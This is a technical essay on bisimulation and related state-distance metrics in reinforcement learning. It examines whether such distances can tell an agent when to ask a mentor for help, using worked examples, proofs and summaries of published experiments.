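It equals 1 if distractions have no effect on the vectors and 0 if they separate observations as much as real differences do.

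In an experiment to isolate the effect of the distance, a SAC agent collected the data while a separate encoder was trained on the distance loss alone. On six tasks, these encoders filtered out some of the distractions, but not as well as an encoder trained only to predict its own next vector. Adding the distance loss to the prediction loss generally did not help. MICo scored relatively low, as expected given its non-zero self-distances.

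A threshold rule depends on the scale of the distances, which the denoising factor does not measure. An encoder with P = 0.2 and N = 0.8 scores 0.6, and so does one with P = 0.02 and N = 0.08. With a threshold of 0.1, typical distances between different states would lead to a question under the first encoder but not under the second. Normalizing the vectors can also change the scale, so that a threshold in units of reward no longer has its original meaning. In SimSR, for example, no distance can exceed 2, even if the values of two states differ by 10.

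The study also doesn't test whether a distance stays useful when the policy changes. Luo and colleagues compute the denoising factor from states that the current policy visits, and they warn against comparing scores between policies because visiting similar states repeatedly can inflate a policy's score. Their generalization tests change the background images but not the policy.

### An exploration bonus in 2026

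Researchers continue to train encoders on distances for a single policy. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) uses such an encoder in a planning model so that irrelevant visual details don't affect the plan. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) cautions that these encoders mainly capture what the reward depends on and may miss other features that matter for control.

Liang and colleagues reward the agent for moving away from the average of a training batch. To address collapse, they compute the distance from predicted rewards instead of observed ones. Their predictor gives each state and action a Gaussian distribution of rewards with a minimum standard deviation. The distance uses the average absolute difference between random draws from two such distributions, which is positive even when the true rewards are equal. If both distributions have the same mean and standard deviation σ, this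 difference is 2σ/√π, about 1.13σ.

This guarantees that the distance is positive, but not that it is informative. If σ = 0.1 throughout a region without rewards and γ = 0.9, all distances there equal 0.113 / 0.1 = 1.13, including the distance from a state to itself. An exact copy of a known state and a dangerous new state would get the same score. The distance could still be informative if σ were larger in unfamiliar states, but the predictor learns σ from the spread of its training data, which can be small just because the agent has seen few cases. The predictor is also trained on discounted sums of several rewards, so the distance no longer compares single rewards as the original definition does.

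The exploration bonus for moving from x to x′ is γΦ(x′) − Φ(x), where Φ is the distance from the batch average. Liang and colleagues prove that adding this bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the proof treats Φ as a fixed function of the state. In training, Φ also depends on the action, the current encoder and the batch. The same state can therefore have a different value of Φ in the next batch, even before the agent takes another step.

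The experiments covered six robot manipulation tasks with image observations and sparse rewards, using three random seeds. The method reached success rates of 98.4% at pushing an object back and 87.9% at pulling an object with a stick, well ahead of the alternatives. In a separate comparison without the bonus, predicted rewards worked better than observed ones on most of the three tasks tested, which supports using predicted rewards to learn useful vectors.

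Experiments in seven mazes without rewards measured how much of each maze the agent visited in 100,000 steps. The method covered 87% of one square maze, compared with 71% for the best alternative, and 47% of a maze with narrow passages, compared with 46%. These results are less informative about bisimulation because the agent received its position directly and did not train an encoder. With no task rewards to compare either, the bonus mostly depended on how far the agent's predicted next position was from the batch average.

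Liang and colleagues' agent changes its policy throughout training, but it recomputes the bonus with the latest networks. None of their reported comparisons keeps a score from one policy and checks it under another. An exploration bonus can work without passing such a test, because it only has to steer the agent towards useful experience often enough, and an inaccurate score usually just wastes some steps. But an agent that uses the score to decide whether to ask for help in t may have only one chance to decide correctly.

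## Distances that cover all actions or all policies

An agent whose policy keeps changing could avoid outdated distances by using a distance that doesn't depend on its current policy. The original bisimulation metric, which takes the largest difference over all actions, is one such distance, and researchers have proposed at least three others. The lax bisimulation metric compares each action with its closest counterpart in the other state. The conservative state-action discrepancy is a version of the original metric that an agent can learn from samples. The all-policies distance is the largest difference in Q^π that any policy π can produce. In the small example, the lax bisimulation distance between s and t is 5, and the other three distances are 10. If the agent always takes a, the π-bisimulation and MICo distances between s and t are 0.

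### Matching each action with its best counterpart

The original metric compares b in one state with b in the other, even if b does something different there. Taylor, Precup and Panagaden (2008) removed this restriction in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*. Their lax bisimulation metric starts by comparing any action u in x with any action v in y:

δ((x, u), (y, v)) = |r(x, u) − r(y, v)| + γ W_d( P(· | x, u), P(· | y, v) )

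For each action in x, it then finds the closest action in y, and for each action in y, the closest action in x. The distance between the states is the largest of these closest-match distances:

d_lax(x, y) = max { max_u min_v δ((x, u), (y, v)), max_v min_u δ((x, u), (y, v)) }

The d inside δ is d_lax itself, so repeated rounds compute it, as with the original metric.

For s and t, δ is 0 between a and a, 5 between a in one state and b in the other, and 10 between b and b. Whichever state we start from, the closest match for a is a, at distance 0, and the closest match for b is also a, at distance 5. The larger of these two distances is 5, so d_lax(s, t) = 5. The 10 between b and b doesn't affect the result because a is always a closer match for b.

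Taylor and colleagues proved that the lax distance lies between the difference in optimal value and the original metric:

|V∗(x) − V∗(y)| ≤ d_lax(x, y) ≤ d(x, y)

In the example, the first inequality is exact, since V∗(s) = 10 and V∗(t) = 5. But the guarantee doesn't extend to the action values of a given action. Consider two versions of Plaut and colleagues' "Heaven or Hell" problem:

| State | Action a | Action b |
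| --- | --- | --- |
| p | pays 1, leads to G | pays 0, leads to H |
| q | pays 0, leads to H | pays 1, leads to G |

Each action in p has a perfect match in q, so the lax distance between p and q is 0. An agent that has learned to take a in p and treats q as familiar would also take a in q and end up in H.

To use the lax distance safely, the agent also needs to know which actions match. When Taylor and colleagues merge similar states, they give matching actions the same name, then use this relabelling to translate the policy back. The agent could use δ, which bounds the difference in Q∗ between any two actions, to find that a in p corresponds to b in q. But the agent can compute δ only if it knows what both actions do in q, and in that case it has little need to copy an action from p.

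Lax bisimulation is more useful for simplifying a problem whose rules are known. Taylor and colleagues tested it on a cross-shaped grid world with a central cell and four arms of six cells. The agent receives a reward in the centre, and each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8. As the merging threshold increased, the number of groups quickly fell to six or seven. The natural number is seven, with one group for the centre and one for each distance from it. The original metric can't easily merge cells on different arms, because "north" leads towards the centre on one arm and away from it on another.

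### Choosing the same action in both states

Liao and colleagues kept the original metric's comparison of identical actions but replaced the Wasserstein distance with MICo's independent draws. Their conservative state-action discrepancy satisfies

D∗((x, u), (y, v)) = |r(x, u) − r(y, v)| + γ Σ_x′ Σ_y′ P(x′ | x, u) P(y′ | y, v) D∗(x′, y′)

D∗(x, y) = max over u of D∗((x, u), (y, u))

The first equation has the same form as the one for the state-action distance D^π. The second takes the worst shared action, whereas D^π averages over the policy's choices. In the challenger-opponent game, the challenger picks one action for both states at every step, but the opponent does not control how the next states are paired.

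When transitions are deterministic, there is only one way to pair the next states, so D∗ between states equals the original metric, and s and t are again 10 apart. Liao and colleagues therefore mainly contribute the comparison of different actions and a way to learn the distance.

Their guarantee covers optimal action values:

|Q∗(x, u) − Q∗(y, v)| ≤ D∗((x, u), (y, v))

An agent can learn D∗ with a variant of Q-learning that Liao and colleagues call Q²-learning. It takes two recorded transitions, one from (x, u) with reward r and next state x′, and one from (y, v) with reward q and next state y′, and updates

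D((x, u), (y, v)) ← (1 − α) D((x, u), (y, v)) + α ( |r − q| + γ max_c D((x′, c), (y′, c)) )

This update uses the same next action c in both next states, choosing the one with the largest distance, whereas the update for D^π draws the next actions from π. The transitions can come from any policy, and changing the agent's policy doesn't change the distance that the update should converge to.

Independent draws can again give a state a non-zero distance from itself. If an action in some state leads to G or H with equal probability, two runs that take it reach different states half the time. The first state's distance from itself is then at least 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5, although the original distance is 0. Randomness in the agent's own policy no longer has this effect, because both runs take the same action. At e = 0.1, the MICo distance from s to itself is 0.81, but the conservative distance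 is 0.

### The largest difference under any policy

The original metric, lax bisimulation and the conservative discrepancy all describe optimal behaviour, but a learning agent's policy is usually not optimal. Le Lan and colleagues propose a distance that covers every policy:

d_∀(x, y) = max over π and u of |Q^π(x, u) − Q^π(y, u)|

By definition, no policy's values for the same action can differ between two states by more than this distance. An agent could therefore compute the distance once and use it throughout training. Action b is worth 10 in state s and 0 in state t under every policy, so the distance between s and t is 10.

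The maximum over policies includes strange policies, such as those that behave differently in identical states. Let s₀′ be the same as the earlier state s₀, except that all its actions lead to s′, an exact copy of s, instead of to s. The original metric puts s₀ and s₀′ at distance 0. But a policy that takes b in s and a in s′ gives s a value of 10 and s′ a value of 5, so the all-policies distance between s₀ and s₀′ is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

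This could be a serious problem for an agent that sees camera images. If each episode has its own video background, some policy acts well with one background and badly with another, so two images of the same situation can be far apart. That large distance is correct for an agent that could follow such a policy, but it would make an agent that treats equivalent states alike ask many unnecessary questions.

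The all-policies distance can also be smaller than the original metric because it compares total returns, while the original adds up the reward gaps at each step. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and, whatever the agent does, one state gives a reward of 0.9 now and another gives a reward of 1 on the next step, as the two actions do in Luo and colleagues' example. The all-policies distance between these states is 0, but the original distance is 1.8.

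The maximum is hard to compute exactly. Le Lan and colleagues note that a finite problem requires checking only a finite set of extreme policies, but this set can be enormous. A problem with 200 states and 5 actions has 5²⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁰, deterministic policies. Le Lan and colleagues therefore sample some of the extreme policies and take the largest difference among those.

Sampling policies can only underestimate the distance, which is the dangerous kind of error for deference. The largest difference between s₀ and t₀, where every action leads to t, is 9, and it occurs only under a policy that takes b in both s and t. If we choose each action in s and t at random, one policy in four does this, so 50 samples would almost certainly include one. But if a difference appeared only when a policy made ten specific choices, each between two actions, 50 random samples would miss it about 95% of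 the time.

### Guarantees and costs

The distances differ most for pairs of states whose actions have different labels or whose differences appear only later. The table gives each distance for five pairs of states.

| Pair | Difference in V∗ | Original | Lax | Conservative | All policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s and t | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| p and q | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
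| t and L | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| s₀ and t₀ | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 9 | 9 |
| s₀ and s₀′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

D^π is 0 for s₀ and t₀ while the agent always takes a. All four distances in the table have the advantage of being positive for this pair, because a later choice could matter. Lax bisimulation can also be larger than the difference in optimal value, as the row for t and L shows. Both states have an optimal value of 5, but no action in L is as bad as b in t.

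The next table gives the guarantees and the computation required for each distance. The computation figures are for 200 states and 5 actions, the size of the problems in Le Lan and colleagues' experiments.

| Distance | Difference it bounds | Work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Q∗ for the same action | 200,000 matching problems per round |
| Lax | V∗ | 1 million matching problems per round |
| Conservative | Q∗ for any two actions | 1 million averages per round |
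| All policies | Q^π for the same action and every π | up to 10¹⁴⁰ policies |

Lax bisimulation needs five times as many matching problems as the original because it compares every action with every other. The conservative discrepancy makes the same comparisons but only needs to compute an average for each. Le Lan and colleagues suspect that computing the all-policies distance is NP-hard, which would make a fast exact method for large problems unlikely.

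### A revised metric that still depends on a policy

In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the group that introduced DBC) address another weakness of π-bisimulation. They object that it compares average rewards, so two states can be at distance 0 even when the policy takes different actions in them and the individual rewards vary. Their revised metric compares the rewards for each pair of actions and then averages the differences.

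The revised distance still depends on the policy. Its definition starts from a given policy π, draws the actions in both states from π, and bounds differences only in V^π and Q^π. Its two equations are the same as those Liao and colleagues had written out for D^π in 2023. If the agent always takes action a, the revised distance between s and t is still 0.

The version used in training changes the distance further. Instead of adding the reward gap to γ times the next distance, it uses

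(1 − c) × reward gap + c × distance between next states

where training adjusts the weight c, which starts at 0.5. A weight below γ weakens the value guarantee, as it did for the modified version of DBC. Suppose two states earn the same rewards for ten steps, after which one leads to G and the other to H. With γ = 0.9, their values differ by 0.9¹⁰ × 10, or about 3.5. With c held at 0.5, the distance is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Even multiplied by 10 to put it on the same scale as the values, it is only about 0.01.

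When Zhang and colleagues applied the revision to MICo, c increased in all nine control tasks. When they applied it to SimSR, c rose in some tasks, fell in others, and fell before rising in the rest. A change in c can therefore change a distance during training, even if the policy and the data stay the same.

### The dispute over pessimism

Although the maximum over actions protects against untried actions, researchers abandoned it because it can make the distance between states with equal optimal values arbitrarily large. In Castro's main example, two such states have different good actions. If the good action gives a reward of K on every step, their original distance is 10K, while their lax distance is 0.

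The states p and q have the same values and distances as Castro's pair with K = 1. A distance of 10 is useless for predicting how much an optimal agent will earn from each state, but it is right for judging whether an action that worked in p is safe in q. Castro's example therefore shows that the original metric predicts optimal value poorly, but also why deference can require comparing actions by label.

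In *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, Castro and Precup (2010) transferred policies from a small problem to a large one, using distances between states to decide which actions to carry over. They found that the original metric's pessimism led to poor transfer, and that less pessimistic variants improved it.

The small example suggests how this can happen. Suppose the agent reaches q and looks for the nearest of two known states, s and L. The best action in s is b, which is also best in q. In L both actions are equally good, so the agent might copy a, which leads to H. The agent should choose s, but the original metric puts both states at distance 5 from q. Because the metric takes the maximum over actions, the distance to s comes entirely from a, even though s and q match exactly on b and an agent copying the best action from s would never take a.

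Liao and colleagues reply that the evidence against pessimism comes only from transfer. They found no theoretical or experimental evidence that pessimism harms the performance of an agent learning its policy online. They accept the maximum because it makes the distance independent of the policy.

The reply is fair for their purpose of training an encoder, but it's less convincing for deference, because an agent that copies a known action in a new state is doing a form of transfer. However, in ordinary transfer the agent has to act on the nearest match even when it is poor, whereas an agent with a mentor can ask. With a threshold of 1, the agent in q would ask the mentor instead of choosing between s and L, so pessimism would lead to an extra question but wouldn't send the agent to H.

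The agent could still ask often, because each additional action can increase the maximum. In a problem with many irrelevant actions, it might ask in almost every state. An agent that has already decided to try b can avoid some of these questions by looking up D∗ for b in both states, which is 0 for s and q.

### Experiments on random problems

Le Lan and colleagues compared distances on 100 random MDPs of the kind used to test MICo, each with 200 states and 5 actions. They tested the original and lax metrics, the yes-or-no versions of both, the largest difference in Q∗ over actions, and the all-policies distance with 50 sampled policies.

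In the first two tests, they picked a random subset of states as known, 50 times per problem, and gave every other state the value of its nearest known neighbour. This is the same as the threshold rule for deference, except that the agent never asks for help.

When they copied V∗, lax bisimulation had the smallest error, well ahead of the distance based on Q∗. When they copied Q∗, lax bisimulation failed to generalize, and its average error fell only in proportion to the number of known states. The distance based on Q∗ did best, and the sampled all-policies distance beat the original metric. These results fit the guarantees, because two states at a lax distance of 0 can have the same best value but different best actions.

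In the third test, Le Lan and colleagues merged states into groups, using between 1 and 200 groups, and ran value iteration on the groups. The distance based on Q∗ again did best. They were somewhat surprised that it beat the all-policies distance, which they had expected to help more while the values were still changing.

These tests measure average approximation error, not whether a distance gives a useful warning. Choosing the nearest neighbour depends only on the order of the distances, so multiplying them all by 100 would not change the results. It could, however, make an agent with a fixed threshold ask in every new state. The random problems probably also contain few traps like H. Each action has about 100 possible next states on average, so most mistakes are easy to recover from.

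### Experiments with learning agents

Liao and colleagues tested Q²-learning on eight image-based tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with 10 random seeds and 500,000 environment steps per run. They compared it with MICo, DBC, DBC with limited vector length, and plain SAC. They tested each method with ordinary backgrounds and with randomly chosen videos behind the robot. Using several videos, instead of the one used in the original DBC tests, made the backgrounds harder to ignore.

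These tasks have continuous actions, so the agent can't check every action to find the maximum. Instead, Liao and colleagues train a second network to propose the shared action that makes two states look most different. If this network misses that action, the learned distance will tend to be too small.

The main score was the average return of the middle half of all runs. Q²-learning scored highest with both ordinary and video backgrounds. Its lead was clear on ordinary backgrounds, but the paper's conclusion describes it only as competitive on video ones. MICo did not clearly improve on SAC, and both versions of DBC were mostly worse than SAC. They did very well on a task in which a robot finger spins an object, but not well enough to make up for poor results on other tasks.

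Liao and colleagues provide more direct evidence about policy dependence with a version of MICo that compares state-action pairs but still follows the current policy. It was not substantially better than ordinary MICo, so comparing state-action pairs doesn't by itself explain the success of Q²-learning. Training the encoder through the network that proposes the worst action also worked poorly, and they conclude that comparing only states isn't enough. But that network's loss rewards larger distances, so the encoder may have failed because training kept pushing states apart.

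Zhang and colleagues reached a different result with the policy-dependent state-action distance. They added their revised metric to MICo and SimSR and trained both alongside DrQ-v2, an algorithm for learning from images. They tested on nine control tasks and three robot manipulation tasks, with three seeds each. The original versions of MICo and SimSR each did worse than plain DrQ-v2 on seven of the nine control tasks. The revised MICo did better than DrQ-v2 on eight, and the revised SimSR did better on all nine. The table gives average returns, out of a possible 1,000, on two of these tasks.

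| Method | Cheetah, run | Reacher, hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DrQ-v2 | 691 | 572 |
| MICo | 483 | 307 |
| Revised MICo | 791 | 963 |
| SimSR | 767 | 95 |
| Revised SimSR | 848 | 857 |

Three seeds are few for results this variable. On the Reacher task, the standard deviation for the original MICo was 265, almost as large as its average return. The DrQ-v2 results came from an earlier paper that used six seeds.

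The new definition of the reward gap may not explain the improvement. The original MICo loss already compares individual sampled rewards, which makes it converge to the average gap between sampled rewards, as Kastner showed. The changes in training were the separate encoder for state-action pairs and the adjustable weight c. Removing either one usually lowered performance in tests on three tasks. Liao and colleagues used a different learning algorithm and network, and either difference could explain why comparing state-action pairs didn't help in their tests.

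Both papers measure how much reward the agent earns, so their results support using these distances to train an encoder. Neither reports how often a small distance wrongly marks a new state as familiar, or how often a large one would cause an unnecessary question.

### Actions without data

To compute the values of 10 for s and t, we have to know what b does in t. An agent that has never taken b in t doesn't know this, whatever definition it uses.

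Castro's sampling method estimates the original metric in deterministic problems. The estimates start at 0. The agent repeatedly draws two recorded transitions with the same action and raises the estimate for their starting states if the comparison gives a larger value. Castro proves that the estimates converge to the true metric if every possible pair of transitions has a positive chance of being drawn. If no record shows b in t, the agent can compare s and t only under a, and their estimated distance stays at 0.

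As with D^π, the entry for b in s and b in t keeps its starting value under Q²-learning. If a neural network estimates this entry instead, the maximum is the largest estimate, whether or not any data supports it, so the learned distance could be too small or too large.

Making a learned distance independent of the policy doesn't prevent collapse either. When the recorded rewards are identical, distances can collapse under Q²-learning just as they can under MICo. Liao and colleagues prove that their distance has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the policy, and argue that this avoids the collapse a poor policy can cause, but an upper limit doesn't force distances to be positive.

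Sampling more policies for the all-policies distance doesn't help, because the value of action b in state t depends on the same missing record under every policy.

With lax bisimulation, an agent that lacks data on some actions can still get the correct distance, but only by coincidence. Suppose the mentor has shown the agent b in s, and the agent knows only a in t. The closest known action in t to b in s is a, at a distance of 5, which happens to be the correct lax distance. The agent would also get 5 if t were an exact copy of s with b still untried, although the correct distance would then be 0. The 5 means only that the known action in t is worse than the best action in s. The agent's records are consistent with any distance from 0 to 10 between b in t and b in s.

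## Which policy to evaluate when deciding whether to ask for help

An agent that has just reached t has to act or ask with the data it has. If it relies on a distance for one policy, it reasons that t is close to s, that it knows how things go from s, and that it can therefore act in t without asking. This argument has four premises:

- The agent knows the outcomes in s.
- The evaluated policy is the executed policy.
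- The estimated distance is accurate at t.
- The reward includes everything that matters.

If all four hold, the value guarantee implies that, with a threshold of 1, the agent's expected discounted reward from t is within 1 of what it would get from s.

### Knowing the outcomes in s

The agent knows s from its own visits or from the mentor's answers, and either source can leave gaps. A run of safe visits reveals little about rare accidents. If an action leads to a trap one time in a hundred, an agent has a 61% chance of trying it 50 times unharmed. For this reason, Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent never observes the probability of catastrophe and learns only from the mentor's answers. But an answer shows only which action the mentor takes, not what the other actions would do.

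Records can also go out of date. Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that if the environment changes, an action the mentor once took in a state may no longer be safe there.

Complete knowledge of s helps only if the outcomes there are good. An exact copy of H is at distance 0 from H, so an agent that knows H would treat the copy as familiar and never ask how to avoid it. A threshold rule must therefore also check whether the known outcome is acceptable.

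### Four choices of evaluated policy

The second premise fails most easily because the agent often computes the distance before deciding what to do. In the small example, the agent goes wrong by evaluating a and then executing b.

The table compares four policies the agent could evaluate, with a threshold of 1.

| Evaluated policy | Distance between s and t | Decision in t | When acting alone is safe |
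| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current policy (always a) | 0 | Acts | If the agent takes a |
| Improved policy (b in both states) | 10 | Asks | – |
| Mentor's policy, if the mentor takes a in both | 0 | Acts | If the agent copies the mentor |
| Worst case over all policies | 10 | Asks | – |

The current policy is the easiest to evaluate because the agent has data on it, but it is the right choice only until the policy next changes.

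The agent should use the distance under the improved policy to decide whether to ask for help, because that is the policy it is about to follow. Here the agent has learned that b is better in s and is about to take b in t as well, which gives a distance of 10. If it knew to switch to b only in s, the distance would be 5, and it would still ask for help.

However, the agent can't compute the 10 without a record of b in t. If it uses its record from s instead, the distance is 0, so it acts alone and ends up in H. The agent must therefore treat the missing record as a reason to ask, whatever distance it calculates.

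Evaluating the mentor's policy has a similar problem. If the mentor takes a in both states, the distance is 0, but this only limits how much the mentor's own reward would differ between s and t. It doesn't limit the difference for an agent that takes b. If a better mentor takes b in s and a in t, the distance is 5. To compute the distance, the agent needs to know what the mentor would do in t, which is what it is deciding whether to ask.

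An agent that uses the worst case over policies doesn't need to predict its next policy. It can also take the worst case over a smaller set of policies. If it will take b with probability at most τ in each state, the largest π-bisimulation distance between s and t is 10τ. If the agent is sure that this probability will stay below 0.1, it could act without asking for help under a threshold of 1.

But considering more policies doesn't supply the missing record of what b does in t. If the agent assumes that b does the same thing in t as in s, the two states look identical, and every policy that treats them alike gives a distance of 0. A worst case protects the agent only if it covers what b might do in t as well as what the agent might choose.

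### Evaluating an optimal policy

Another candidate is an optimal policy, which doesn't change as the agent learns. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well using one helps an agent carry behaviour over to new situations. In their jumping task, the agent sees an image of an obstacle and can move right or jump. It has to jump at exactly the right distance from the obstacle. The task has 286 versions, with different obstacle positions and floor heights, and the agent trains on 18 of them.

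Under an optimal policy, states equally far from the start can be at π-bisimulation distance 0 even though the agent should jump in one and keep moving in the other. States s and w in the earlier section have the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compare optimal actions instead of rewards. Their policy similarity metric satisfies

d(x, y) = TV( π∗(x), π∗(y) ) + γ W_d( P^π∗(· | x), P^π∗(· | y) )

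where π∗ is an optimal policy and TV is the total variation distance between its action probabilities in the two states. The metric puts s and w at distance 1, because the best action is b in one and a in the other.

The next table gives the percentage of test versions solved, averaged over 100 runs. All three methods used data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. The columns are for training versions that were spread widely, clustered together, or picked at random.

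| Training | Wide | Narrow | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data augmentation only | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| With π-bisimulation for an optimal policy | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| With the policy similarity metric | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

Training the encoder on the π-bisimulation distance made the agent worse at new versions of the task. This is the most direct evidence so far that a small distance can mislead an agent that copies actions, although here the evaluated policy was already optimal. The two encoders also used different training losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distance. When both used the contrastive loss, which pulls matching states together and pushes others apart, the agent solved 23.1% of the wide test set with π-bisimulation and 87.0% with the new metric. With the new metric and the loss used for DBC, it solved only 17.5%.

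Agarwal and colleagues also prove a bound for an agent that copies the optimal action from the nearest known state at every step. The discounted total difference between its action probabilities and the optimal ones is at most (1 + γ) / (1 − γ) times the distance from its starting state to the nearest known state, or 19 times that distance when γ = 0.9. They note that π-bisimulation can't provide such a bound. But they don't consider the copying scheme practical, because computing their metric requires knowing the optimal action in the new state. An agent that knew this action wouldn't need to ask for help.

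### Accuracy at the new state

An agent has no data on a state it has just reached, so the learned distances for that state depend on how the neural network generalizes from other states. The distances may also have collapsed, which Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn can happen when rewards are rare.

Searching for the nearest known state makes errors worse, because it picks the smallest estimate, which is often too low. Suppose t is truly 3 away from every known state, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single estimate falls below a threshold of 1 about 2.3% of the time. With 50 known states, at least one estimate falls below it about 68% of the time. The agent therefore becomes more likely to find a false match as its memory grows, even if the estimates stay equally accurate. Errors in a real network are correlated, which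 weakens this effect, but a threshold that worked with a small memory may still be too loose for a large one.

### What the reward leaves out

These distances ignore anything that doesn't affect the reward. This is useful when states differ only in a background video, but not when they differ in damage that the designers forgot to penalize. A state where the agent receives a reward of 0.5 at every step forever while ruining something valuable is at distance 0 from L.

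Discounting can also hide harm that the reward does include. If two states earn the same rewards for k steps, after which one leads to G and the other to H, their distance is 10 × 0.9^k. This falls below 1 once k reaches 22, so an agent with a threshold of 1 would treat the two states as similar even though one ends in a permanent trap. A discount factor closer to 1 gives more weight to later rewards, but it also makes the distances larger and more sensitive to policy changes.

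### Assuming the worst about untried actions

Cohen and Hutter's agent handles missing data without a distance between states. It considers many world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the whole history so far, and uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities. On each step, the agent

- keeps the most probable world-models until their total probability exceeds a set level β, such as 0.95
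- rates each policy by its lowest value in any of these models, and picks the policy with the highest rating
- draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and computes the value of following that mentor in that world
- asks the mentor if this value exceeds its own policy's rating by more than a random positive amount, or if the rating is 0

Values are rescaled to between 0 and 1, so in the small example G has value 1, L has 0.5 and H has 0. Suppose the agent in t knows what a does and has two equally probable models of b. In one, b gives a reward of 1 and leads to G, and in the other it gives a reward of 0 and leads to H. With β = 0.95, the agent keeps both models. The worst case is 0 for b and 0.5 for a, so the agent takes a if it acts alone.

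The agent may still ask, in case the mentor can do better. If it samples the model where b leads to G and a mentor who takes b, the mentor's value is 1. If the random amount is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent then asks with probability 0.25. If it also considers the mentor equally likely to take a or b, it asks 1 time in 16 overall. This low rate is safe because the agent avoids b when it doesn't ask. If it knew nothing about either action in t, the worst case would be 0 for both and it would always ask.

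The agent's own experience can't rule out the model in which b is ruinous, because that model and the true one make the same predictions until someone takes b in t. Cohen and Hutter build their main safety proof on this fact. For any event that has never happened, they consider a world-model that matches the true world until the event and then gives a reward of 0 forever. If this model has prior probability w, the chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β) / w. For w = 0.001, β must be at least 0.99999 for this bound to be 1% or lower.

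The event has to be simple enough for the agent's models to compute, but the designers don't have to describe it or include it in the reward. When the reward leaves out something important, this gives the agent some protection that no distance based on rewards can provide.

Cohen and Hutter's analysis also shows that data lets even an ideal learner predict accurately only for certain policies. They prove that the agent's predictions become accurate for policies it almost follows, meaning that its probability of taking each action stays above some fixed fraction of the policy's probability of taking that action. An agent that always takes action a meets this condition for its own policy, but not for one that takes b.

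A pessimistic agent can do more than imitate its mentor. As β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action the mentor would never take, but it can choose among the mentor's actions. If a mentor flips a fair coin between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0.5, the agent takes the better action more than half the time. In the long run, the value of its policy is at least as high as that of the mentor's, and the probability of asking for help falls to 0. The proofs don't establish how soon this happens, and the exact calculation is intractable except for very simple sets of models.

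### Carrying the mentor's answers over to similar states

Plaut and colleagues avoid that calculation by assuming local generalization. Let π^m be the mentor's policy, and let μ(x, u) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe on the current step after taking action u in state x. The assumption is that some constant K satisfies, for all states x and y,

|μ(x, π^m(x)) − μ(x, π^m(y))| ≤ K ‖x − y‖

Both terms on the left are evaluated at the present state x, one with the mentor's own choice in x and the other with the answer the mentor gave in y. The right side uses the Euclidean distance between numerical descriptions of the two states, although Plaut and colleagues allow other metrics. For an MDP, the assumption is instead that the total variation distance between the next-state distributions P(· | x, π^m(x)) and P(· | x, π^m(y)) is at most K ‖x − y‖.

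A small π-bisimulation distance doesn't satisfy this assumption. If the mentor takes b in s and a in t, copying the answer from s to t leads to H instead of L, so the total variation distance is 1. But the π-bisimulation distance under the policy that always takes a is 0, so no K is large enough.

Evaluating the mentor's policy helps with this pair, since the distance is then 5 and K = 0.2 is enough. But it fails for p and q, the two versions of "Heaven or Hell", which are at distance 0 under an optimal mentor's policy but need different actions.

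Some other distances do come with a suitable guarantee. If the mentor is optimal and d is the original bisimulation metric, moving from x to y changes V∗ by at most d(x, y), and it changes Q∗ for any given action by no more than that either. Copying the mentor's answer from y to x therefore costs at most twice the distance:

V∗(x) − Q∗(x, π^m(y)) ≤ 2 d(x, y)

This is a form of local generalization for values, with K = 2.

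If the mentor's policy is deterministic, the policy similarity metric computed for that policy satisfies the assumption itself with K = 1. When the mentor takes the same action in two states, the left-hand side is 0. When it takes different actions, the left-hand side is at most 1 and the distance between the states is at least 1. But the original metric requires the outcome of b in t, and the policy similarity metric requires the mentor's answer in t. The agent doesn't have this information until someone acts or answers in t.

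A distance that depends on the agent's policy also undermines the limit on the number of questions. Plaut and colleagues derive this limit by counting how many past questions are needed to cover the state space at a fixed scale. If a policy change increases the distance between known and new states, the agent may have to ask again in regions it had already covered, and the count no longer applies.

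Even when local generalization holds, keeping each copied answer close to its source isn't enough to prevent catastrophe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that, without further assumptions, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually in the worst case. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections and makes a different action safe in each, so an answer in one section gives no information about the next. With 10,000 sections and K = 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of 0.000025, but an agent that guesses wrong half the time for a million steps has about a 4 in a million chance of avoiding catastrophe.

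The agent's mistakes therefore have to be rare as well as minor. The distance limits the harm from each disagreement with the mentor. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn, so that learning limits how often the agent disagrees.

The number of questions is still large when states have many dimensions. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 100,000 questions in two dimensions and 530,000 in ten. Plaut and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm needs exact distances. They compare this to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one is a major open problem.

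### Possible safeguards

No published experiment seems to use a π-bisimulation or MICo distance to decide when an agent asks for help. Recent work treats the two subjects separately. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) compares a trained policy for requesting help with three other triggers, including a threshold rule. In simulation, robots using the trained policy explored more area and made more progress after each request. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) uses a one-policy bisimulation distance in studying whether language-model agents behave consistently. The following safeguards are therefore inferences from theory.

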